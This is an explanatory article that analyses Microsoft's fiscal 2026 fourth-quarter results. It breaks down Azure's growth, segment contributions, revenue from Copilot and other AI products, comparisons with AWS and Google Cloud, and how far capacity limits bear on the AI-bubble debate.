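# Microsoft's July 2026 results: 18% revenue growth, Azure above $100 billion, and what they say about an AI bubble

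## What Microsoft reported on July 29, 2026

Microsoft, best known for Windows and Office, now makes most of its revenue from services it delivers over the internet. One of these is Azure, which rents computing power, storage, databases and AI models to other organizations. On July 29, 2026, Microsoft published its results for April to June 2026. Quarterly revenue was $90.0 billion, up 18% from a year earlier. The chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Azure's annual revenue had passed $100 billion for the first time.

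Gerut (2026), in *Microsoft's cloud just hit a new milestone*, reported that technology shares had been falling for several days because investors feared that the largest AI companies' spending on data centers would not bring returns fast enough. But Microsoft's shares rose about 9% in the hours after the announcement.

Most of the figures below come from Microsoft's press release (Microsoft, 2026). The annual totals for its cloud businesses come from its published remarks from that afternoon's conference call with investors (Microsoft, 2026).

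| | April–June 2026 | Growth on a year earlier | Fiscal year 2026 | Growth on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $90.0 billion | 18% | $331.8 billion | 18% |
| Operating income | $40.6 billion | 18% | $155.2 billion | 21% |
| Net income | $35.8 billion | 31% | $133.7 billion | 31% |
| Earnings per share | $4.81 | 32% | $17.95 | 32% |
| Microsoft Cloud revenue | $59.3 billion | 27% | above $214 billion | 27% |
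| Azure revenue | growth rate only | 43% | above $100 billion | 41% |

Microsoft's fiscal year 2026 ran from July 1, 2025 to June 30, 2026. April to June 2026 was its fourth quarter, and July to September 2026 is the first quarter of fiscal 2027. Some of the company's forecasts use the calendar year instead, so "2026" can mean either the fiscal or the calendar year.

### Revenue, profit and what analysts expected

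Microsoft's revenue, the value of what it sold in the period, before any costs, was $90.0 billion. It spent $29.5 billion on providing its products and services and $19.9 billion on research, marketing and administration. That left $40.6 billion in operating income, the profit from running the business. Net income, the profit after interest, tax, and gains or losses on investments in other companies, was $35.8 billion, or $4.81 a share across about 7.44 billion shares.

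News reports sometimes confuse Microsoft's revenue with its earnings. Huamani (2026), in *Microsoft beats Wall Street expectations with $90B in revenue*, wrote for the Associated Press that the company "earned $90 billion, or $4.81 per share". The $90 billion was revenue, and the $4.81 was earnings per share. Earnings of $90 billion would have been about $12 a share. The headline of Thurrott's *Microsoft Earnings Up 18 Percent to $90 Billion* makes the same mistake, though the article gets the figures right. Axios' *Microsoft tops estimates as Azure passes $100 billion annually* correctly reports that Microsoft earned $35.8 billion on revenue of $90 billion.

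All the growth rates compare a period with the same period a year earlier. This matters for single quarters because Microsoft's sales are seasonal. According to its legally required annual report, *Form 10-K* (2026), revenue is generally higher in the fourth fiscal quarter (April to June), when customers sign more multi-year contracts. Comparing that quarter with January to March would mix the seasonal effect with underlying growth.

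Exchange rates also affect the comparison. Microsoft sells in many currencies and reports in dollars, so a weaker dollar raises its reported revenue even if it sells nothing extra. Growth in "constant currency" removes this effect by applying last year's exchange rates to this year's sales. On that basis, quarterly revenue grew 17% rather than 18%. Currency movements added $391 million, which raised growth from 17.2% to 17.7%, so the actual difference is about half a percentage point before rounding. The effect was larger for the full year, when revenue grew 16% in constant currency.

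Microsoft also reports profit in two versions. GAAP profit follows generally accepted accounting principles, the standard US rules. Non-GAAP profit leaves out gains and losses on Microsoft's stake in OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. That stake added $480 million to net income in the latest quarter and subtracted $1.6 billion in the same quarter of 2025. Without it, net income was $35.3 billion, or $4.74 a share, up 22% from a year earlier instead of 31%. Both versions include a gain on Microsoft's stake in Anthropic, a rival developer, because the adjustment covers only OpenAI.

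Before the announcement, analysts surveyed by the data company FactSet expected revenue of $87.62 billion and earnings of $4.24 a share. Microsoft's revenue was about 2.7% higher than that. Estimates differ between sources, and Axios used one from Yahoo Finance of only $86 billion, which makes the same result look like a larger surprise. Analysts had forecast 40% quarterly growth for Azure, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft’s stock rises 9% on strong Azure revenue growth* (2026), and Microsoft reported 43%.

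Huamani compared analysts' forecast of $4.24 a share with Microsoft's GAAP earnings of $4.81, while SiliconANGLE used the non-GAAP figure of $4.74. The non-GAAP comparison is probably fairer, since analysts usually forecast on a company's own adjusted basis. By that measure, Microsoft beat the forecast by 50 cents. Microsoft said one-off items not included in its April forecast, chiefly the Anthropic gain, contributed 27 cents a share, so roughly half of that margin had little to do with selling software or computing.

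### How Azure earns money from AI

A business that wants to use AI at scale needs specialized chips, a building with enough power and cooling to run them, and usually a model that someone else has trained. Microsoft sells all of this as a service through Azure.

In the simplest arrangement, Microsoft rents out computing capacity by time. Customers can pay by the second with no long-term commitment, or get lower prices by committing to a fixed hourly spend for one or three years. Those who want to run their own AI models can rent dedicated AI chips by the hour. A hospital group might rent a few for an afternoon to analyze scans, and an AI developer might rent many thousands for years.

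Most businesses don't want to manage chips, so they pay to use a finished model instead. They pay by the token, a small piece of text. Microsoft's documentation for Foundry, its Azure service for building with AI models, defines a token as roughly four characters of ordinary English. Customers pay for both the tokens they send and those the model produces. In the documentation's example, a programmer submits 1,000 tokens of code for translation into another programming language and receives about 1,000 back, for a total of 2,000.

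Prices vary by model. In July 2026 Microsoft (2026) listed GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's most capable model on the service, at $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. At those prices, the code translation would have cost 3.5 cents. It would have cost 0.7 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest model in the same family. When the more advanced GPT-6 Astra arrived in September, Microsoft priced it at $10 and $50, or 6 cents for the same job. A company whose software made a million such requests a month would pay $35,000 for Sol.

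Token charges follow use closely, but other charges do not. Customers can reserve a set amount of model capacity by the month or year, as Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service pricing overview* explains, and those who have customized a model pay an hourly fee to keep it available even when nobody is using it. AI revenue is therefore only a rough guide to how much work customers get from AI.

Azure's data centers also run Microsoft's own AI assistants. The main one, Microsoft 365 Copilot, works inside programs such as Word and Excel and had over 30 million paid users, or "seats", by the end of June. Nadella told analysts on the call that cloud customers, Microsoft's researchers and products like Copilot all draw on the same supply of chips, so giving more to one leaves less for the others. Microsoft counts Microsoft 365 Copilot subscriptions as revenue in the division that sells Office, outside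 Azure. It counts GitHub Copilot, an assistant for programmers, under "Azure and other cloud services", the category that grew 43%.

Azure is part of a wider total that Microsoft calls Microsoft Cloud. Microsoft defines this total as Azure and other cloud services, the online business version of Microsoft 365 (including Copilot), the commercial part of LinkedIn, and Dynamics 365, a set of programs for tasks such as accounting and sales. Microsoft Cloud's $214 billion includes Azure's $100 billion, so adding the two would count Azure twice. A headline such as MediaPost's *Microsoft Cloud Services Surpass $100B* (2026) could lead readers to confuse the two, because Microsoft Cloud was already more than twice that size.

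The growth rates are just as easy to confuse. Azure grew 41% over the whole fiscal year and 43% in its last quarter, while Microsoft Cloud grew 27% over both periods. None of these figures measures AI alone, because Azure also includes a lot of ordinary storage, databases and computing.

### Terms for spending, cash and contracts

Microsoft's capital expenditures, its spending on long-lasting assets such as data centers and chips, were $41 billion in the quarter. That includes $5.6 billion of finance leases, which are long rentals that accounting rules treat much like purchases, often because the lease covers most of a building's working life. Microsoft leaves out operating leases, which are closer to ordinary rent. Two identical data centers can therefore affect the reported figure differently, depending on the terms of the lease.

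Starting July 1, 2026, Microsoft increased the estimated useful life of its data center and office buildings, the number of years it expects to use them, from 15 years to 25. A company spreads the cost of a building over its useful life and records a portion as an expense each year, which is called depreciation. Depreciation on a $15 billion data center would reduce profit by $1 billion a year over 15 years, or by $600 million a year over 25. The company spends the same amount of cash on the building in both cases.

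Free cash flow doesn't depend on how long a company assumes its equipment will last. It is the cash from operations minus the cash paid for property and equipment. From April to June, Microsoft's operations brought in $55.4 billion and it paid $35.8 billion for property and equipment, which left $19.6 billion.

Microsoft's contract backlog was $678 billion at the end of June, up 84% in a year. The backlog, which Microsoft calls commercial remaining performance obligation, is the value of business customers' signed commitments that the company has not yet counted as revenue. If a bank signs a three-year, $30 million contract and uses a third of it in the first year, $10 million becomes revenue and $20 million remains in the backlog.

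Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, separated "frontier model companies" from the other customers that signed those contracts. These are the developers of the most advanced AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft sells computing power to both companies, resells their models to its own customers, and owns a stake in each.

Hood also forecast that Microsoft's revenue for July to September 2026 would be between $89.85 billion and $90.95 billion.

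### Which document holds what

The press release is the quickest source for the headline figures. It also contains the income statement, balance sheet and cash flow statement (all marked as unaudited), growth rates in constant currency, and the calculation of non-GAAP profit from GAAP profit. Microsoft sent the release to the US securities regulator on the same day with its *Form 8-K* (2026), a short notice of important events. The company "furnished" the release rather than "filed" it, and filed documents carry stricter legal liability for misleading statements.

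The release omits much of what bears on AI. It gives Azure's growth for the quarter but not for the year, and it contains no forecasts. Total capital expenditures, the amount of finance leases, comments on customers outside the frontier model companies, and guidance all come from the earnings call, where Nadella described products and customers and Hood went through the finances. The call is also the most promotional of the sources. Executives choose which statistics to mention, and a figure such as "revenue more than doubled" is hard to weigh without a dollar amount.

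The annual report is longer. It covers the full year and includes an independent auditor's report, a detailed account of the risks to Microsoft's business, and definitions of terms that the company uses loosely elsewhere. Readers can use it to check what a label such as "Azure and other cloud services" includes.

### Sound spending or continued spending

People who call AI a bubble claim that AI investment and share prices have risen beyond what future AI profits can justify. Because this claim is about the future, one quarter of strong sales does not directly contradict it. Customers may later decide that the AI services they are buying were not worth the price, and Microsoft's new data centers may stay busy but never earn back their cost. Still, Azure's annual revenue is above $100 billion and growing by 41%, which would be unlikely if there were no real demand.

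## Where the 18% growth came from and what Azure's $100 billion measures

Azure grew faster than Microsoft's other main businesses but did not produce all of the company's 18% growth. Revenue rose by $13.57 billion, from $76.44 billion in the April–June quarter of 2025 to $90.01 billion in the same quarter of 2026. Microsoft reported this revenue in three segments. Intelligent Cloud contains Azure, technical support and server software that customers run on their own machines. Productivity and Business Processes contains Microsoft 365, LinkedIn and Dynamics 365. More Personal Computing contains Windows, Surface computers, Xbox and search advertising.

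| Segment | April–June 2025 | April–June 2026 | Change | Growth | Share of total increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent Cloud | $29.88 billion | $39.31 billion | +$9.43 billion | 32% | 69% |
| Productivity and Business Processes | $33.11 billion | $37.85 billion | +$4.74 billion | 14% | 35% |
| More Personal Computing | $13.45 billion | $12.85 billion | −$0.60 billion | −4% | −4% |
| Total | $76.44 billion | $90.01 billion | +$13.57 billion | 18% | 100% |

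The last column divides each segment's change by the total change. A segment's share of the increase depends on its size as well as its growth rate. Productivity and Business Processes grew only 14%, but on a base of $33 billion that added $4.7 billion, about a third of the total increase. Intelligent Cloud added 12.3 percentage points to Microsoft's growth and Productivity and Business Processes added 6.2, while More Personal Computing subtracted 0.8.

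In September 2026 Microsoft published revenue by product line for the past eight quarters. "Server products and cloud services", the line that then included Azure, grew by $9.22 billion. Microsoft 365 for businesses added $3.60 billion, LinkedIn $0.57 billion, Microsoft 365 for consumers $0.33 billion, search advertising $0.27 billion and Dynamics $0.24 billion. Revenue from Windows and devices fell by $0.32 billion, or 7%. Xbox revenue fell by $0.55 billion, and within it, revenue from content and services, such as games and subscriptions, fell 10%.

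A small part of the increase came from the timing of revenue. Microsoft records revenue from a cloud subscription gradually over its term, but when a business licenses software to run on its own computers, Microsoft records much of the contract's value at the start. Hood told analysts on the July call that several large, long licensing contracts helped raise revenue from the installed part of business Microsoft 365 by 19%. She expected that revenue to shrink by a mid-single-digit percentage over fiscal 2027. Revenue from all of Microsoft's productivity and server licensing grew by only $0.73 billion, about 5% of the total increase.

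### The same growth rate from a different mix

Microsoft's revenue had already been growing at about 18% for a year. It rose 18% in April to June 2025, according to Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), which covers the July 2025 investor call. Growth over the next three quarters was 18%, 17% and 18%. The headline rate for the June 2026 quarter therefore doesn't show a sudden surge in AI sales.

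Intelligent Cloud's share of the revenue increase rose from a little over half in April to June 2025 to 69% a year later. In the earlier quarter, all three segments grew: Intelligent Cloud by 26%, Productivity and Business Processes by 16%, and More Personal Computing by 9%. All three were still growing in July to September 2025, according to Microsoft's *Earnings Release FY26 Q1*.

More Personal Computing's revenue first fell year over year in October to December 2025. Small declines in that quarter and the next exactly offset a gain in July to September, so the segment's revenue for the nine months to March 2026 was the same as a year earlier. Its $597 million decline for fiscal 2026 therefore all came from the final quarter.

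The quarterly metrics in Microsoft's *Earnings Release FY26 Q4* show that revenue from Windows licenses sold to PC makers and from Microsoft's own devices grew 3% in the June 2025 quarter and fell 7% in the June 2026 quarter. Revenue from Xbox content and services grew 13% in the June 2025 quarter and fell 10% a year later.

Hood attributed the fall in Windows revenue mainly to weaker demand for PCs and to unusually high sales a year earlier, when customers were replacing old machines before Microsoft stopped supporting Windows 10. Revenue still exceeded Microsoft's forecast because PC makers and distributors were stocking up as component prices rose. The comparison was also difficult for Xbox, because Microsoft's own games had sold well in the same quarter of 2025, when it released *Oblivion Remastered*.

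Both declines lowered total revenue, though neither is evidence about demand for AI. If More Personal Computing's revenue had stayed level, Microsoft's revenue would have grown 18.5% instead of 17.7%.

### How large Azure is

In July 2026 Microsoft gave Azure's growth rates but not its exact revenue, so outsiders had to estimate it from the previous year's figure. Nadella told investors in July 2025 that Azure's annual revenue had "surpassed $75 billion". Growth of 41% would bring that to about $106 billion.

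That estimate is approximate. Nadella gave $75 billion as a minimum, although Gerut described Azure as growing 41% over "last year's $75 billion", as if the figure were exact. The 41% is also rounded, so actual growth could be anywhere from 40.5% to 41.5%.

This estimate is consistent with Microsoft's other figures. "Server products and cloud services", which consists of Azure and server software, brought in $98.4 billion in fiscal 2025 and $129.4 billion in fiscal 2026. Subtracting $75 billion and $105.75 billion for Azure leaves $23.4 billion and $23.7 billion for server software, an increase of about 1%. Microsoft's annual report also gives 1% growth for server software.

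On September 2, 2026, Microsoft announced that it would start publishing Azure's revenue every quarter and released the figures for the previous two fiscal years. Azure's revenue for fiscal 2026 was $101.94 billion, up 40% from $72.61 billion. The fiscal 2026 figure is about $4 billion below the estimate because Microsoft narrowed its definition of Azure at the same time.

The July figures used the category "Azure and other cloud services". According to the annual report, it included:

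- computing and AI services that customers pay for according to use
- the online version of GitHub, where programmers store and share code
- healthcare services formerly sold under the Nuance name
- virtual desktops, which are Windows computers that run in a data center and appear on the user's screen
- other cloud services.

The new definition keeps the virtual desktops and the services that customers pay for by use. Microsoft moved GitHub, its other online tools for developers, and Security Copilot (an AI assistant for security teams) to its Microsoft 365 category. It moved the healthcare services to a new category called "Industry solutions".

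Microsoft did not publish the revenue of the products it moved, but it can be roughly estimated from the company's totals. Two of the new categories, "Industry solutions" and "Search and advertising", together brought in $45.2 billion in fiscal 2026. They consist of LinkedIn, Dynamics, search advertising and the healthcare business. The first three account for $44.0 billion, which leaves about $1.2 billion for healthcare, including some software that customers install themselves. The developer and security products would then make up most of the remaining gap, probably around $3 billion.

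Azure's revenue for the fiscal year passed Nadella's $100 billion milestone even under the narrower definition. Azure grew 40% or 41%, depending on the definition. Comparing $101.9 billion under the new definition with $75 billion under the old one would understate that growth at 36%.

The October results used the new, narrower definition of Azure. Azure's revenue for July to September 2026 was $33.17 billion, up 48%, according to Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026). Dividing by 1.48 gives $22.4 billion for the same quarter of 2025. That agrees with the $22.38 billion Microsoft listed in September under the new definition, so the October figure leaves out GitHub and the other products Microsoft moved out of Azure.

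### Azure's growth by quarter

The dollar figures make it possible to separate Azure from the rest of Microsoft. The last column shows the growth of Microsoft's revenue excluding Azure, under the new definition.

| Quarter | Microsoft's total growth | Azure growth, old definition | Azure growth, new definition | Azure revenue, new definition | Growth of the rest of Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
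| April–June 2025 | 18% | 39% | not published | $20.7 billion | not available |
| July–September 2025 | 18% | 40% | 40% | $22.4 billion | 12% |
| October–December 2025 | 17% | 39% | 39% | $24.1 billion | 9% |
| January–March 2026 | 18% | 40% | 40% | $26.0 billion | 10% |
| April–June 2026 | 18% | 43% | 42% | $29.4 billion | 9% |
| July–September 2026 | 19% | not published | 48% | $33.2 billion | 7% |

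Azure grew by 39% or 40% in each of four quarters, and then growth sped up. The headline rates for the last two quarters, 43% and 48%, are not directly comparable because Microsoft changed the definition between them. On the new definition, growth rose from 42% to 48%.

GitHub probably explains much of the difference between 43% and 42%. In the three previous quarters, growth rounded to the same rate under both definitions. In June 2026, Microsoft began charging for GitHub Copilot by usage, and customers used more of it than the company had expected. Azure's growth beat analysts' forecast for that quarter by three points, roughly one of which came from products that Microsoft no longer counts as Azure.

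Exchange rates made Azure's acceleration look smaller than it was. A weaker dollar added about a point to Azure's growth in each of the previous three quarters but nothing in the June 2026 quarter. In constant currency and on the old definition, growth rose from 39% to 43%, compared with a reported rise from 40% to 43%. Hood attributed the better-than-expected result mainly to getting more work out of existing chips and installing new ones sooner, while demand exceeded Microsoft's capacity.

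It also helps to compare dollar increases from quarter to quarter, because a yearly growth rate reflects the previous 12 months. Azure's quarterly revenue rose by $1.9 billion between the December and March quarters, and by $3.4 billion between the March and June quarters. Part of that jump may be seasonal, since the increases a year earlier were $1.2 billion and then $2.2 billion. Seasonality explains the next increase less well, because Azure's revenue rose by $3.8 billion between the June and September quarters of 2026, compared with $1.7 billion a year before.

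Growth in the rest of Microsoft slowed over the same period, from 12% in the September 2025 quarter to 9% in the June 2026 quarter and 7% in the quarter after that. Azure made up about a third of revenue in the June 2026 quarter but accounted for $8.7 billion, or 64%, of the increase. If Azure had grown only as fast as the rest of the company, Microsoft's revenue would have risen about 9% instead of 18%.

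Microsoft's total growth held steady at 18% because Azure's growth sped up while growth in the rest of the company slowed. Azure's growth rate is therefore better evidence of how fast cloud demand is rising than the company-wide figure. A slowdown at Azure would also reduce Microsoft's total growth more than it would have a year earlier.

### How Azure compares with Amazon and Google

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, passed $100 billion in annual revenue in 2024, well before Azure did, and is still larger. AWS's revenue was $45.98 billion in July to September 2026, according to Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026). Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled to $30.71 billion in the same quarter, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026).

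| Business | Revenue, July–September 2026 | Growth | Increase on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | $45.98 billion | 39% | about $13.0 billion |
| Azure, new definition | $33.17 billion | 48% | $10.8 billion |
| Google Cloud | $30.71 billion | 103% | about $15.6 billion |
| Microsoft Cloud, which includes Azure | $63.9 billion | 30% | $14.8 billion |

Azure's revenue rose from 68% of AWS's in the September 2025 quarter to 72% a year later. But AWS added more dollars because it started from a larger base, so its lead grew from $10.6 billion to $12.8 billion a quarter.

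Amazon (2026) gave AWS's "annualized revenue run rate" as $184 billion, which is the latest quarter's revenue multiplied by four. Azure's $101.9 billion is the revenue Microsoft recorded over 12 months, so comparing the two would exaggerate AWS's lead. By Amazon's method, Azure's run rate after the September quarter was about $133 billion.

AWS is a closer match for Azure than Google Cloud is, because AWS and Azure sell much the same services. Google Cloud's figure also includes Google Workspace, a set of office programs that competes with Microsoft 365, which Microsoft reports outside Azure. A Microsoft figure comparable to Google Cloud's would be between Azure's $33 billion and Microsoft Cloud's $64 billion, so Google Cloud is further behind Microsoft than its gap of about $2.5 billion with Azure suggests.

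Google Cloud's revenue also includes sales of complete computer systems built around Google's own AI chips (TPUs). Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, called these sales "a meaningful contributor" to the quarter's growth (Haranas, 2026, *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*). Selling a system can bring in revenue sooner than renting out the same computing power over several years. Some of the 103% growth may therefore come from equipment deliveries, which could vary a lot from quarter to quarter.

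Despite these differences, the comparison suggests that Azure did not grow mainly by taking customers from its largest competitors. AWS's growth also sped up, from 37% in the June quarter to 39.3% in the September quarter, its fastest in nearly five years (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). Spending on cloud services rose quickly across AWS, Azure and Google Cloud, which together took in about $110 billion in the September quarter, up from roughly $70 billion a year earlier.

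Amazon and Google also publish operating income for their cloud businesses, which was $17.8 billion for AWS in the September quarter and $11.1 billion for Google Cloud. Microsoft does not publish this figure for Azure. eWeek's *Microsoft to Report Azure Revenue Quarterly, but Margins Remain Undisclosed* (2026) pointed out that investors still cannot tell how profitable Azure is or how much of its revenue comes from OpenAI.

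## What customers bought, and how far supply limited sales

Microsoft does not publish how much of Azure's revenue comes from AI, so the only evidence on whether AI demand drove the growth is older disclosures, one company-wide AI figure and various product statistics.

### AI's share of the growth

Microsoft used to disclose how much AI services contributed to Azure's growth. When Azure grew 31% in October to December 2024, Microsoft attributed 13 percentage points of that to AI services, whose revenue had grown 157%. AI was therefore about 16% of Azure's revenue at the time. If Azure's revenue a year earlier was 100, AI made up 8.3 of it, because 157% of 8.3 is 13. AI revenue then grew to 21.3, out of a total of 131.

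In the next quarter, Microsoft attributed nearly half of Azure's 33% growth (16 points) to AI. Its later reports don't give this split. For July to September 2025, when Azure grew 40%, Microsoft mentioned only "continued growth across all workloads", and it repeated the phrase for January to March 2026.

The closest figure since then is from April 29, 2026, when Microsoft announced that its "AI business" had passed an annual revenue run rate of $37 billion, up 123% in a year. If Microsoft calculated that rate by multiplying the quarter's revenue by four, as Amazon does for AWS, AI brought in about $9.25 billion from January to March, or 11% of the company's total revenue of $82.9 billion.

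Nadella and Hood repeated the figure on that day's investor call, but neither defined "AI business" in the remarks Microsoft (2026) published. The term presumably covers the AI computing and models that customers buy through Azure, including purchases by OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as Copilot subscriptions. Some of that revenue comes from outside Azure, so subtracting $37 billion from Azure's annual revenue does not give Azure's non-AI revenue.

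Microsoft's annual AI revenue run rate grew 123% from about $16.6 billion a year earlier, so quarterly AI revenue rose by roughly $5.1 billion. That was around 40% of the $12.7 billion increase in Microsoft's total revenue, or about seven of the 18 percentage points of growth. Azure's revenue rose by about $7.4 billion. Even if all the new AI revenue had gone through Azure, it would explain only about 70% of Azure's growth, and ordinary cloud services would account for the rest.

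AI and ordinary services are hard to separate, though, because some of Azure's non-AI growth would probably not have happened without AI. A company that builds an AI agent to answer customers' questions, for example, also needs somewhere to store the conversations. Nadella said in April that revenue from Cosmos DB, one of Azure's databases, had grown 50% because of AI applications. In July he reported 55% growth for another database service, PostgreSQL, and said that ordinary processors matter as much as AI chips for running agents.

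Microsoft gave no new run rate with its July results. The highlights of *FY27 Q1*, its press release for the following quarter, don't include one either. An article that explains the June quarter with the $37 billion figure is using the previous quarter's number.

### What 30 million Copilot seats are worth

Microsoft 365 Copilot has the clearest sales figures of any Microsoft AI product, though they are recent. In October 2025, Directions on Microsoft (2025), an analyst firm that specializes in the company, noted that Microsoft still disclosed no sales numbers for it. Directions on Microsoft (2026) put the count at 15 million paid seats at the end of 2025 and 20 million one quarter later. By the end of June 2026, there were more than 30 million.

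| End of | Paid seats | Annual revenue at $30 a month | Annual revenue with 20% to 40% off |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 15 million | $5.4 billion | $3.2–4.3 billion |
| March 2026 | 20 million | $7.2 billion | $4.3–5.8 billion |
| June 2026 | 30 million | $10.8 billion | $6.5–8.6 billion |

Foley (2026), in *Microsoft*, reports that the retail price is $30 per user per month and that many customers now get discounts of 20% to 40%. Since some still pay full price, revenue from the seats is probably between the figures in the last two columns.

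Even the highest estimate of revenue from Copilot seats is a small share of Microsoft's total. If seats rose steadily from 20 million to 30 million during the June quarter, customers held 25 million on average. At full price, those would have brought in $2.25 billion, or 2.5% of Microsoft's quarterly revenue. Copilot seats therefore account for at most a sixth of the $13.57 billion increase in quarterly revenue from a year earlier, even if they brought in nothing then.

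By the same arithmetic, 20 million seats could have produced no more than $7.2 billion of the $37 billion AI run rate in March. At least $29.8 billion a year must have come from other products, most likely from renting out computing power and selling access to models.

Thirty million Copilot seats is also less than 7% of the Microsoft 365 installed base, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Azure Tops $100 Billion As Microsoft Reports FY26 Q4 Results*, which takes this to mean that Copilot has plenty of room to grow. So far, though, more than nine in ten people who have Microsoft 365 at work don't have a paid Copilot seat.

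The larger deals suggest that big organizations have moved past small trials of Copilot. Accenture has over 740,000 seats, HSBC has committed to 200,000, and ten other customers, including Boeing and Procter & Gamble, each bought at least 60,000 in the June quarter. A few of the largest buyers, such as Accenture, Infosys and Wipro, also earn money by helping other companies install Microsoft's software, which gives them a reason to adopt Copilot early that an ordinary manufacturer doesn't have.

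Microsoft also reported "millions of seats" of E7, a $99-a-month package that went on sale in the spring. E7 includes Copilot, so adding its seats to the 30 million would probably count many of them twice.

### Seats bought and seats used

An employer can buy a Copilot license for someone who never uses it. Microsoft publishes several statistics on use, all rising, but it doesn't give a starting number for most of them. Nadella said in July that conversations per user had nearly doubled in a year and that average weekly engagement was "on par with Outlook and Teams". He didn't explain what counts as engagement, or whether the comparison includes license holders who don't use Copilot.

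Nadella also said that customers were reaching "high usage" within days of deployment, compared with months a year earlier. High usage meant that over 80% of a customer's users were active in a given month. Foley reports this as the time it takes to get customers to buy a license, but Nadella was describing use after deployment. The 80% measure is fairly easy to meet, since someone who tries Copilot once in a month would normally count as active.

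Microsoft gave no new count of Copilot seats in October. Nadella said instead that daily users had risen by nearly 50% in three months and more than fivefold in a year (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*). Daily use is a better sign of habit than monthly use, but without a seat count we can't tell whether license holders were using Copilot more or there were more license holders. The number of seats had grown by half in the previous quarter.

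Use alone does not show that customers benefit. Microsoft's most specific claim of a benefit concerns NHS England, which is rolling out Copilot to 505,000 clinicians and staff. Nadella said a trial found that Copilot saved employees an average of 43 minutes a day.

If that is accurate, the purchase is easy to justify. Saving 43 minutes a day over 20 working days is about 14 hours a month. If an hour of an employee's time costs $30, a $30 license pays for itself by saving one hour a month, or three minutes a day. Even if the real saving were a tenth of what the trial found, Copilot would still be worth buying, provided staff used the time well.

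Nadella did not describe how the trial measured the 43 minutes, and the figure's value as evidence depends on the method. When participants estimate their own savings, the average partly reflects their enthusiasm. Volunteers also tend to be keener on a new tool than their colleagues. A much stronger test would give Copilot to randomly chosen staff and compare their output with everyone else's. It would also show whether the time saved led to more appointments or shorter waiting lists, which an average time saving cannot show.

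Microsoft's other examples have similar limits. Nadella said in April that HSBC had used Microsoft's agents to cut the time it takes to resolve customers' problems by over 30%. That is closer to a business result than minutes saved, but Microsoft chose which customers to name and left out those that gave up on Copilot.

Rebecca Wettemann, an analyst at the research firm Valoir, told SiliconANGLE that customers' spending on tokens had yet to show a real return, and that companies whose early AI experiments had been expensive failures now hesitated to put AI into everyday use. On the April call, Keith Weiss of Morgan Stanley asked who would pay for all this, since the bank's surveys of technology chiefs showed excitement about Microsoft but no increase in expected technology budgets overall. Nadella replied that the money would come from the costs that agents cut and the revenue they add.

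If customers' budgets stay flat, growing AI sales must partly replace other purchases. That can help Microsoft while hurting another software company, and AI sales would then overstate AI's contribution to the wider economy.

### Paying by use: Foundry and GitHub Copilot

Products billed by use give better evidence of demand than those billed by seat, because customers who stop using them stop paying. Azure's Foundry service had 100,000 customers at the end of June, and its revenue had more than doubled in a year. Microsoft didn't publish the revenue itself, so the growth rate doesn't show how much Foundry added to Azure's sales. The customer count doesn't show this either, because a student project and a bank each count as one customer.

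Large customers probably matter most. In April, Nadella said that over 300 customers were on track to process more than a trillion tokens each on Foundry during the year. At July's list prices for GPT-5.6 Sol, a trillion tokens would cost between $5 million, if they were all input, and $30 million, if they were all output. At those prices, 300 such customers would spend between $1.5 billion and $9 billion a year. With GPT-5.6 Luna they would spend about a fifth as much, and big customers may negotiate discounts. The range is too wide to estimate Foundry's revenue, but it shows that a few hundred companies could be spending billions of dollars a year between them.

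GitHub Copilot offers a more direct test, because on June 1 Microsoft switched from flat subscriptions to charging by use. Under the flat subscriptions, a programmer who set an AI agent to work for hours paid the same as one who asked a single question a day. Heavy use raised Microsoft's costs without raising its revenue, and Hood named it as one reason for lower profit margins in the March quarter.

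Nadella reported afterward that "Copilot revenue accelerated over 60% quarter-over-quarter". Part of that came from customers paying for work that their subscriptions used to cover, so it doesn't mean demand rose 60%. The wording also leaves it unclear whether revenue rose by 60% or its growth rate did. Businesses kept adding seats after they saw the bill, and usage exceeded Microsoft's forecast, which is better evidence of demand.

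Only one month of the June quarter fell under the new system, so the following months are a better guide. Millward reports that customers' use of credits for GitHub's agent features more than doubled in the September quarter. Programmers, or their employers, were still willing to pay once each extra task had a price. Microsoft's claim of 50 million GitHub Copilot users is much weaker evidence, because it does not separate paying users from non-paying ones.

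Microsoft is now extending the same approach to office work. In July, it added usage-based charges to Cowork, a Copilot feature that carries out longer tasks. Hood said in October that she expected office workers to adopt this pricing more slowly than programmers had. For small businesses, Microsoft planned to turn this pricing on by default from December 1, with an adjustable limit on each user's monthly spending, so some of the resulting revenue may come from customers who never actively chose to spend more.

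### When capacity sets the growth rate

Microsoft could probably have sold more Azure services than it did. Hood said in July that customer demand "continues to exceed available capacity". She had said the same in April, when she expected the shortage to last at least through the end of 2026. While demand exceeds capacity, Azure's revenue depends mainly on how much computing power Microsoft can get running and what it charges for it.

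When supply limits sales, sales can grow faster or slower than demand. Suppose customers want 120 units of computing power one year and Azure can supply only 100, so it sells 100. The next year they want 150, and Azure can supply 143. Sales have grown 43% but demand only 25%, because Azure's shortfall shrank from 20 units to 7. If customers had wanted 240 units in the second year, demand would have doubled and sales would still have grown 43%.

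Azure's growth rose from 40% to 43%, above the 39% to 40% in constant currency that Hood had forecast in April. Most of the extra growth came from supply-side improvements, which freed capacity that Microsoft sold within the quarter. The rise is therefore not good evidence that demand was speeding up.

Nadella gave examples of these improvements. Over the fiscal year, Microsoft nearly halved the time between a new AI chip's arrival and its first use at data centers in the company's largest regions. Since the start of the year, engineers have also quadrupled the amount of Copilot work Microsoft's systems can process. When Copilot needs fewer chips for the same work, Microsoft can rent the spare ones to Azure customers, which raises Azure's revenue even if no new building opens.

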